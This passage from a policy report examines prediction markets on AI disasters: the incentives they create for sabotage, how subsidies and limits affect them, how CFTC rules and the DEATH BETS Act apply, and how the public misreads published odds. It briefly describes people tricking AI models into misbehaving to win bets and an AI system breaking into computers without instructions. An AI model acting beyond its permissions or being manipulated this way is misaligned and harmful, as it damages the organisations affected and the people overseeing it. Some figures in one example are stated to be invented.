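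A profit of $1,078 would cover only the false tip. The $1.2 million that prosecutors say a Google engineer made on Polymarket would cover the first three, but that money came from popular questions about internet searches. Kalshi's contract on a safety pause drew $27,258 in more than a year, so there was far less to win.

Anyone prepared to commit mass murder for money could also make more money elsewhere, for example by betting against the shares of the companies they planned to attack. *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), a proposal from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), puts trading on registered prediction markets at just over $25 billion in 2025, compared with about $31 trillion for the futures markets the CFTC regulates.

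The realistic danger is therefore that somebody stages a small incident, which is easy to do, to win a bet. People already trick AI models into misbehaving for fun, and a contract on "an unauthorised action by an AI agent" would pay them for it. The contract could exclude actions that a person ordered, but that helps only if investigators can see the person's instructions. A contract that requires at least $1 million of damage is safer, because causing that much damage is harder and carries a heavier penalty. But it would leave out most of the small incidents that happen often enough to test whether prices are accurate.

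### Subsidies, limits and identity checks

A subsidy can greatly increase the reward for causing a disaster. For Carol to expect $368 from discovering that a 1% risk was really 2%, the sponsor needed an LMSR with *b* = $94,000. Suppose somebody who could cause the disaster bought YES in the same market until the price reached 50 cents:

- they would get $94,000 × ln 99, or about 432,000 contracts
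- they would pay $94,000 × ln(0.99 / 0.50), or about $64,000
- they would gain about $368,000 when the disaster happened

A saboteur could earn a thousand times as much from the market as an honest researcher, because the saboteur can make the event certain, while the researcher has only found that it is slightly more likely than people thought.

A limit on how much each trader can spend doesn't solve this, because contracts on unlikely events are cheap. With $850, the old limit on PredictIt, the saboteur could still gain almost $60,000. Limiting the number of contracts is better, because a trader with 1,000 contracts can collect at most $1,000. But the same limit would cut Carol's expected gain from $368 to about $10, and she would probably stop doing the research.

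Limits also fail if one person can open many accounts, as a large Polymarket trader did during the 2024 election, so exchanges need to know who their customers are. A separate CFTC rule requires them to collect data on traders' identities, with new reporting requirements starting on 29 January 2027 (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). Identity checks should deter anyone who would have to explain why they bought 1,000 contracts the day before an incident, but they work less well against someone who asks a friend to place the bet.

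### What American law forbids

The main restriction is the "special rule" in the Commodity Exchange Act, the law that governs American futures markets. The rule lets the Commodity Futures Trading Commission block an event contract that involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or any activity unlawful under federal or state law, if the commission finds the contract contrary to the public interest. The commission can add similar activities by regulation, so it could add AI disasters.

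A 2011 regulation turned this power into something closer to a flat ban by stating that exchanges "shall not" list such contracts. In June 2026 the CFTC proposed judging contracts individually, and it approved the final rule on 4 December. Hindustan Times' *US backs prediction markets with new rules on betting* reports that the rule takes effect 60 days after official publication, which means February 2027 at the earliest. Senator Adam Schiff wants Congress to strike the rule down, but President Trump could veto such a measure.

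An exchange can still list a contract by certifying that it follows the law. The CFTC then has 10 days to begin a review and 90 days to finish it, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026). If the commission issues no order by then, the contract can stay listed. The commission can ask an exchange to suspend trading during a review but can't require it, as the June proposal acknowledged. A one-month contract on an AI attack could therefore pay out before the commission decided.

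The commission weighs several factors, including the value of the information a contract provides. A hospital might use the price of a contract on AI cyberattacks to decide how much to spend on backup systems, which would count in the contract's favour. It would also help the contract's case if a ban were likely to send traders to foreign exchanges with less supervision. Unclear settlement terms, a high risk of manipulation and a temptation to misuse secrets would count against the contract.

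One of the June proposal's factors is a problem for AI safety markets, because it gives a contract less public value if the only people with any insight into the event can't legally trade. Kalshi's pause contract already bars the AI companies' staff from trading. Outside experts can still form a reasonable opinion about a pause, but they would know much less about the result of a secret safety test.

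The commission expects to block nearly all contracts that settle directly on terrorism, assassination or war. It argued in June that someone who learns of a plot should tell the authorities instead of trading, and warned that attackers could buy NO to make their target look safe. The proposal's claim that these contracts have very little informational value is less convincing, because the commission also worries that people will use them to profit from military secrets, and such trading would put real information into prices. The better argument is that the police or the army should get that information first and privately.

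### The DEATH BETS Act

Congress may remove some of the commission's discretion. The Senate passed the DEATH BETS Act by voice vote on 19 November 2026, making it the first bill aimed at prediction markets to pass either chamber (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Senate passes first-ever prediction market bill as Democrats turn up heat*). The House of Representatives must approve it by 3 January, when the session ends (This Week in Gambling, *US Senate Passes DEATH BETS Act*). It had not become law as of early December.

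The bill would ban two kinds of contract on exchanges registered with the CFTC. The first, according to Project Euthyna's *Senate passes DEATH BETS Act, banning prediction-market wagers on war* (2026), is any contract that expressly refers to terrorism, assassination, war, US military operations or an individual's death. The second is any contract whose outcome would probably depend mainly on somebody's death, even if the wording doesn't mention death.

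The exchanges have already withdrawn some contracts on their own. The Block, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that Polymarket removed one on the detonation of a nuclear weapon after criticism on social media. Kalshi's contract on Ali Khamenei's removal from power shows how hard it is to keep death out of a market. Kalshi didn't count death as removal, so that nobody could win the bet by having him killed. But this excluded one of the most likely ways for a leader to lose power in a war, and traders who correctly expected Khamenei to lose power didn't get the full payout.

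Under the June proposal, excluding some kinds of death can keep a contract legal. A contract on whether a leader is "out of office" involves assassination, because an assassin could make it pay. The exchange can avoid this by listing which ways of leaving office count, such as losing an election, resigning or dying naturally. But a contract that mentions natural death might break the DEATH BETS Act, if courts read its ban on referring to death literally.

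### Four AI contracts

Nobody has yet tested either set of rules on a contract about an AI disaster. The table gives the likely results for four examples:

| Contract | CFTC's special rule | DEATH BETS Act, if it becomes law |
|---|---|---|
| An AI model scores at least 90% on a named benchmark by 30 June | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| A government agency reports that an AI system broke into another organisation's computers without a person's instructions | Unclear | Probably doesn't apply |
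| A political group uses AI to shut down a city's electricity for more than 24 hours | Almost certainly blocked | Banned if the contract mentions terrorism or war, otherwise unclear |
| An AI disaster kills at least 1,000 people before 2029 | Probably blocked, unless the terms exclude attacks and other crimes | Probably banned |

The benchmark contract is the easiest to list. A benchmark has rules and a measurable result, but it isn't "gaming" because companies don't take part for recreation or to entertain people. An AI chess tournament might count as gaming. The exchange must still make sure that a contract isn't easy to manipulate, and a benchmark contract might be if one company can decide when to publish its score.

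The cyber incident is harder to classify because two of the CFTC's examples support different answers. In June the commission said that a contract on whether the fraudster Bernard Madoff is convicted doesn't involve unlawful activity, because a conviction is a lawful act by a court. By the same reasoning, publishing a report about an AI break-in is a lawful act by an agency. But the commission also said that a contract on a cyberattack that shuts down New York's electricity involves terrorism, even though the contract relies on a government agency to identify the attackers. An exchange would have a better case if its contract paid out on the publication of the report and mentioned the break-in only as the report's subject.

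It is also unclear whether a break-in by an AI system acting on its own counts as unlawful activity. Computer crime laws generally punish people who deliberately enter a system without permission. If no person intended the break-in, it may not be a crime, although the company that ran the AI might have broken some other law.

A contract on the yearly number of AI-related break-ins would probably be safer. The June proposal would allow contracts on general crime rates, because the figures are useful and the contracts don't reward any particular crime. One more break-in would rarely change who gets paid, unless the total was already close to the number in the contract. A sponsor could also learn more from a trend than from a single incident. But somebody would need to publish a reliable count.

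The electricity contract closely resembles the CFTC's example of terrorism. Leaving out the word "terrorism" wouldn't help with the CFTC, which looks at what could make the contract pay out. It might help under the first part of the DEATH BETS Act, which depends on what the contract expressly mentions.

The death toll contract covers both accidents and attacks. An AI system might kill 1,000 people by mismanaging a hospital network, or a terrorist might use an AI system to make a poison. The June proposal would treat the contract as involving terrorism unless its terms excluded terrorist attacks. With that exclusion, the price would not reflect the risk of deliberate misuse, which is a large part of what people fear from AI. The exclusion would also need careful wording, since a contract that says "deaths from terrorism do not count" expressly refers to terrorism.

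It is also unclear whether a toll of 1,000 counts as "an individual's death" under the bill. A court would probably apply the ban, because it would be strange to ban a bet on one death and allow a bet on 1,000. It is less clear whether the ban covers accidents that endanger lives. Schiff criticised a Polymarket bet on whether NASA's Artemis II spacecraft would explode, but that bet could pay out without anyone dying. A contract on financial losses from an AI accident might be legal for the same reason.

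These rules would bar American exchanges from offering markets on much of what sponsors want to know. Abaluck's AI forecasters could still estimate the chance that an AI-assisted biological attack kills a million people, because nobody would be trading. Forecasting sites and expert panels could also continue to ask such questions.

### Outside the American exchanges

The special rule and the DEATH BETS Act apply to exchanges registered with the CFTC. Manifold isn't one, so its play-money markets on deaths from AI should be able to continue. Play money also removes most of the financial reason to cause harm, although a user could still stage a minor incident to improve their ranking.

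Polymarket's international exchange is outside the CFTC's registration system, so the new bans wouldn't directly apply to it. A US ban might even increase trading there, which would make sabotage harder to investigate because the traders are anonymous. Americans who use foreign exchanges can still face prosecution at home, as the Maduro insider-trading case shows.

American states could add their own restrictions. They and the CFTC are fighting in court over whether sports contracts are gambling, and the Supreme Court may have to decide, according to The Block's *CFTC moves to cement sports betting oversight with public interest rule* (2026). If the states win on broad grounds, an exchange may also have to check whether each state allows bets on AI.

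Great Britain mostly treats such trades as gambling. Its Gambling Act 2005 defines betting to include bets on the chance of anything happening, so it can cover a bet on an AI accident. A business that offers such bets generally needs a licence from the Gambling Commission, which can cancel a bet it finds substantially unfair. Cheating is a crime, which could cover a trader who stages an incident to win. The act has no equivalent of the American list of five activities, so the regulator and the licensed business would have more discretion to decide whether a particular bet on an AI disaster was acceptable.

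## Do published odds inform or reassure the public?

Most people who hear the odds on an AI disaster will probably see them on television, in an article or in a chatbot's answer rather than on an exchange. They will usually get only a percentage and a short title, while a trader on Kalshi can also check the contract's rules, the offers to buy and sell, and how much money has changed hands.

### From the exchange to the screen

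In December 2025, CNN became Kalshi's first major news partner. Axios' *CNN strikes prediction data partnership with Kalshi* (2025) reported that Kalshi's prices would feed a live on-air ticker and that CNN would not work with any other prediction market. Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, said CNN would not pay for the data. TheWrap's *Inside Media's Risky Bet on Explosive Prediction Markets* cites a source who said that Kalshi pays both CNN and CNBC, although the companies haven't published the terms. CNBC also owns a small stake in Kalshi and earns money when its viewers become Kalshi customers.

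Dow Jones made an exclusive deal with Polymarket in January 2026. Dow Jones journalists can build charts from Polymarket's prices, and the company planned to show odds on company earnings beside analysts' estimates. The Free Press lists other deals between Kalshi and Fox and between Polymarket and Substack. An opinion article in The Intercept (2026) notes that most news organisations have no such deal.

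CNBC's editor-in-chief, David Cho, told TheWrap that the odds are not definitive but are useful on subjects with little other data. This is sensible, but coverage has often been less careful. In *How Kalshi infects the news*, Legum (2026) counted at least 115 CNN segments on Kalshi's odds between December and early July, and 58 CNBC articles that did little more than describe a Kalshi market. In at least 22 cases, CNBC covered Kalshi without disclosing its financial relationship with the company. CNBC replied that it discloses such relationships when they are directly relevant, but Popular Information's *Kalshi, CNBC, and CNN respond* found nearly identical articles with and without the disclosure.

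Viewers who see market odds on television can miss how little money moved them. On 7 January, two CNN presenters discussed a 43% chance that Donald Trump would acquire part of Greenland. One called it a "very high chance", and the other said that many people had made bets. Legum found that the price had risen from 30% to 39% between 3 and 5 January, briefly reaching 60%, on only $24,000 of YES purchases. A contract on an AI disaster would probably attract less money, so a handful of worried people could produce a similar headline.

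Rohanifar, Ahmed and Sultana argue in *Prediction Laundering* (2026) that this loss of context is built into the exchanges. They say people bet to hedge, to follow a rumour or because they know something, and the website combines these bets into one percentage that outsiders trust too much. The study drew on observation of Polymarket and sessions with 27 people, so it can't show how many readers are misled.

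Chatbots may become a more important source of market odds for the public than television. In Asterisk, Dan Schwarz points out that people already ask chatbots for forecasts without calling them that, for example by asking about the risks in a business plan. Someone who gets a market price from a chatbot can ask what the contract covers and how much people have traded, which they can't do with a television ticker. But they have to know to ask, and the chatbot may not have that information.

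### How people read a probability

Readers can misunderstand a probability even when a journalist reports it correctly. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, showed 4,151 Americans a forecast for an imaginary Senate race. Some saw the candidate's expected share of the vote, some saw the matching chance of winning, and some saw both. These were the average answers when the candidate was well ahead:

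| What people saw | Vote share they expected | Chance of winning they reported |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

People who saw the 87% chance of winning expected a landslide. Some had confused the chance of winning with the vote share. Among those who saw only a chance of winning, 8.6% gave almost exactly the same figure for the vote share. A market on an AI incident has no vote share, but a viewer could easily mistake a 3% price for the share of experts who expect an incident.

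Westwood and colleagues also tested whether forecasts change behaviour. They gave 1,171 people $15 each, assigned them to teams and let them pay $1 to vote for their team. Participants gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it didn't. When a forecast moved 20 percentage points away from even odds, voting fell by 3.4%. Someone who hears that an AI disaster is very unlikely may similarly see less reason to demand precautions, although the experiment didn't test this.

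It is hard to predict whether people will exaggerate a small risk or dismiss it. Nathaniel Rakich, a former editor at the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, told CJR's *A Bet Is Not a Poll* (2026) that people see 70% and round it up to 100%. Yet the people who saw 87% in the Senate experiment reported an average chance of only 70%. Yang, Mortenson and colleagues (2024), in *In Dice We Trust*, describe a model that allows for both errors:

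probit(perceived chance) = *α* + *β* × probit(stated chance)

The probit is a function that, like log-odds, is zero at 50% and grows without limit near 0% and 100%. If *α* is 0 and *β* is 1, people take the number at face value. Suppose *α* is 0 and a newspaper reports a 3% chance of an AI incident:

- if *β* is 1.5, readers treat the chance as about 0.2%
- if *β* is 0.5, they treat it as about 17%

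Researchers have to estimate *β* from people's choices, and a value from election forecasts may not apply to AI disasters. The Senate experiment used only chances between 13% and 87%. Westwood and colleagues cite research suggesting that people give too much weight to vivid, very rare events, which would make alarm more likely than calm. They also cite evidence that people understand frequencies better than the probability of a single event. A newspaper could therefore write that traders expect about three out of 100 situations like this one to end in a serious incident.

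Yang and colleagues also studied trust by showing 498 participants forecasts for ten simulated presidential elections and asking them to choose which forecasting website to rely on. Websites with a short text summary, or with a chart in which each dot stood for an equally likely result, kept the most trust. Trust also depended heavily on whether the forecasts seemed to come true. This is a problem for rare events. If the real chance of an AI incident were 10% a year, a market that always gave 3% would seem right in nine years out of ten, so people might come to trust it more even though it underestimated the danger.

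Even some people who bet find the numbers confusing. *Prediction market visualizations, betting, and uncertainty* (Sah, Markant and colleagues, 2026) analysed discussions of charts on a Reddit forum about Kalshi. Users asked whether a figure was a probability, a price or a payout, and why the percentages for different outcomes didn't add up to 100%. One complained that the site showed 42%, the last traded price, beside a cash value based on a different price. The study selected comments in which people interpreted charts, so it doesn't measure how common the confusion is. But television viewers have less reason than bettors to work out what the numbers mean.

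### Who uses the forecasts?

Survey estimates of how many people see market odds differ. FiftyPlusOne's *How Americans feel about prediction markets* (2026) describes an Ipsos poll, finished on 1 March, in which 42% of Americans had not heard of prediction markets and 3% had used Kalshi in the past six months. In a February poll for the investment firm Paradigm (2026), 36% of 1,008 registered voters said they used prediction markets. More than half of those users, or 19% of all voters polled, looked at the odds without betting, according to BeInCrypto. Paradigm's pollster recruited people from an online survey exchange, and the two polls may have defined use differently.

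Trust in prediction markets depends strongly on age. Scripps News (2026) surveyed 2,000 registered voters in April and found that 44% of all respondents, and 67% of those in Generation Z, trusted the markets to predict accurately. People who trust the markets may trust scientists even more, so the figures don't show whether a low market price would outweigh an expert's warning.

There is less evidence that anyone acts on the forecasts. Markets help people follow known risks more than they reveal new ones. The clearest beneficiaries Schwarz identifies are energy traders and shipping companies during the 2026 Iran war. No hospital system or disease agency seems to have adopted Kalshi's COVID-19 forecasts. Metaculus has published well-calibrated forecasts for more than ten years with little effect on institutions, so the exchanges' gambling reputation can't fully explain why institutions make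 little use of forecasts.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suggested four possible reasons why busy markets hadn't transformed society by January 2026:

- news organisations hadn't caught on yet
- probabilities make little difference to most decisions
- public debate had improved without anyone noticing
- the exchanges had the wrong questions

The first reason has weakened, since CNN alone had aired more than 100 segments on Kalshi's odds by July. The second is often true, but it depends on the decision. Suppose a hospital can spend $200,000 on backup systems that would prevent a $5 million loss from an AI cyberattack. The backup is worth buying if the chance of an attack is above 4% ($200,000 / $5 million). A rise from 3% to 5% should therefore change the hospital's decision, but a rise from 20% to 40% should not, because the backup is worth buying at either level.

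The fourth reason applies best to AI safety. Alexander wanted to know, among other things, whether AI will be misaligned, meaning that it will pursue goals its makers did not intend. Exchanges have trouble with such questions because they are slow or impossible to settle. A contract on cyberattacks over the next year would be more useful to the hospital, but the hospital would need to know whether to trust the price.

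### When is a low price reassuring?

A low price is evidence of safety only if bad news would have raised it. Suppose there are 1,000 AI systems, each with its own contract on a serious incident, and 200 of the systems have a hidden flaw. In thin markets, hardly anyone looks for the flaws, so the price stays at 3% for most of the flawed systems. In well-funded markets, traders find most of the flaws and push those prices up:

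| Type of market | Flawed systems priced at 3% | Sound systems priced at 3% | Chance that a system priced at 3% is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin | 180 of 200 | 760 of 800 | 180 / 940 ≈ 19% |
| Well-funded | 40 of 200 | 760 of 800 | 40 / 800 = 5% |

Before seeing any price, we would give each system a 20% chance of being flawed. A 3% price in a thin market should barely change that estimate, but the same price in a well-funded market should make us more confident that the system is sound.

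Money alone isn't enough to make a market behave like the second one. People who can recognise a flaw must also be free to trade, and most exchanges bar the company's own staff. Outside testers could take their place if the company gave them enough access and allowed them to trade. The company also must not control the market, because a sponsor that chose the questions, approved the traders and settled the outcome could keep the price low without buying any contracts. None of these conditions would help with a catastrophe that traders don't expect to survive, since they wouldn't expect to collect their winnings.

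Readers can partly check these conditions by looking at how the price reacted to earlier incidents. If a contract on AI break-ins stayed at 3% after a company disclosed a break-in that might count, the low price is no reason to feel reassured. If the price jumped only after the disclosure, traders were reacting to the news. A rise before the disclosure would be better evidence that the market could warn people, though somebody might also have leaked the announcement.

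### The same 3% from two markets

Suppose two exchanges each show a 3% chance that a government agency will report a serious incident involving a particular AI model by 31 December. The first has few orders. The highest bid is 1 cent, and sellers offer 200 contracts at 5 cents and 300 at 8 cents. On the second, a foundation has funded an LMSR market maker with *b* = $300,000 and could lose up to about $1.05 million.

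Carol is thinking of studying the model. If she did so and discovered that the real chance was 10%, she could expect to earn:

- $16 on the first exchange, by spending $34 on all 500 contracts
- about $15,900 on the second, by spending about $22,500 to raise the price to 10 cents

She would probably do the research only if the second market existed. A ticker would show the same 3% for both. A careful journalist would look up the details below, some of which are invented to complete the example:

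| What to check | First market | Second market |
|---|---|---|
| Trading in the past month | $60 | $400,000 |
| Cost of raising the price to 10 cents | $34 | About $22,500 |
| Who may not trade | The company's staff | The company's staff, but outside testers may |
| Who pays for the market | Nobody | A foundation with no stake in the company |
| Independent forecast | None | An expert panel's median of 4% |

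For the first market, the most accurate report would be that an exchange lists the question but too few people have traded to give a useful estimate. For the second, a newspaper could write:

"Traders see about a 3% chance, or 3 in 100, that a government agency will report a serious incident involving the model by 31 December. Incidents that no agency reports do not count. A foundation with no stake in the company funds the market, and the company's staff may not trade. A separate panel of experts gave a median estimate of 4%."

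A market price is only an approximate probability because, as *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026) notes, fees and out-of-date offers can also affect it. CJR notes that pollsters often publish a margin of error, while exchanges give a single number. The gap between the best offers to buy and sell is a poor substitute for a margin of error, because it can be very small even when every trader is guessing.

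If the exchange pays the news organisation, the report should disclose that too. Vincent, in *The Media Needs to Dig Deeper Into the Value Claims*, recommends disclosing the payment on screen or somewhere equally accessible. The article in The Intercept calls for forbidding reporters to cite markets as valid forecasts. That seems too strict for elections, where the main markets have done about as well as the best models, but close to the right rule for thinly traded contracts on AI. A ticker has no room for these details, so it is a poor place to show odds on AI disasters.

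### Alarm, expertise and gambling

Published odds can also cause needless alarm. After a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship in early May 2026, Polymarket's traders gave a 19% chance that the World Health Organization would declare a hantavirus pandemic that year. By 1 June their estimate had fallen to 5%, with about $14 million traded, according to Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science*. An infectious-disease researcher told the magazine that the chance of a global outbreak was "very, very low". Bill Hanage, an epidemiologist at Harvard, thought the bets might reflect anxiety left over from COVID-19, and so "tell you something about how the public feels".

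The first price after an AI accident could be just as misleading, because frightened people can bet within minutes while experts may need days to find out what happened. Newspapers would most want the price in those first hours, when it is least reliable. The hantavirus price fell as more information arrived, so a newspaper that waited a week or two would have given its readers a better estimate.

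Traders sometimes agree with experts. In the same article, Polymarket traders put the chance of 2026 being the hottest year on record at 34%, and the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather put it at 28%. Anyone can look up temperature data, so traders didn't need to be climate scientists to make a reasonable estimate. They have much less information when the evidence is a company's private safety test. A headline such as "markets see little danger from AI" could make the opinions of a few amateurs sound like a scientific consensus, so a separate expert forecast should appear beside the price.

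News coverage can also draw people into gambling. In June, CNBC showed a Kalshi QR code beside the odds on the California governor's race. CJR's *Odds and Ends* (2026) raises a particular concern about older people, who watch a lot of cable news and make up a growing share of American gamblers. The advocacy article *CNN Begins Showing Gambling Odds On News Under Kalshi Partnership* cites a 2025 paper from University College Dublin that found an average return of −22% after fees across Kalshi's contracts. The return on the average dollar may differ, but casual bettors should expect to lose. Alexander, who had promoted prediction markets for years, expressed regret for any part this advocacy had played in the growth of sports gambling.

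On 12 August 2026, the New York City Council said it was examining how Kalshi, Polymarket, Coinbase and Gemini Titan advertise (CBS News, *New York City probing Kalshi, Polymarket and other prediction markets*, 2026). It is looking into allegations that Polymarket used or allowed social media influencers to attract young adults with videos of trades that never happened, or of losing bets presented as profitable. The inquiry concerns advertising rather than the accuracy of the odds, but a company that earns money from trading has a reason to make its prices sound both exciting and authoritative. Kalshi's prices are public, so a news organisation that thinks a price on AI risk is worth reporting can report it without a commercial deal or a QR code.
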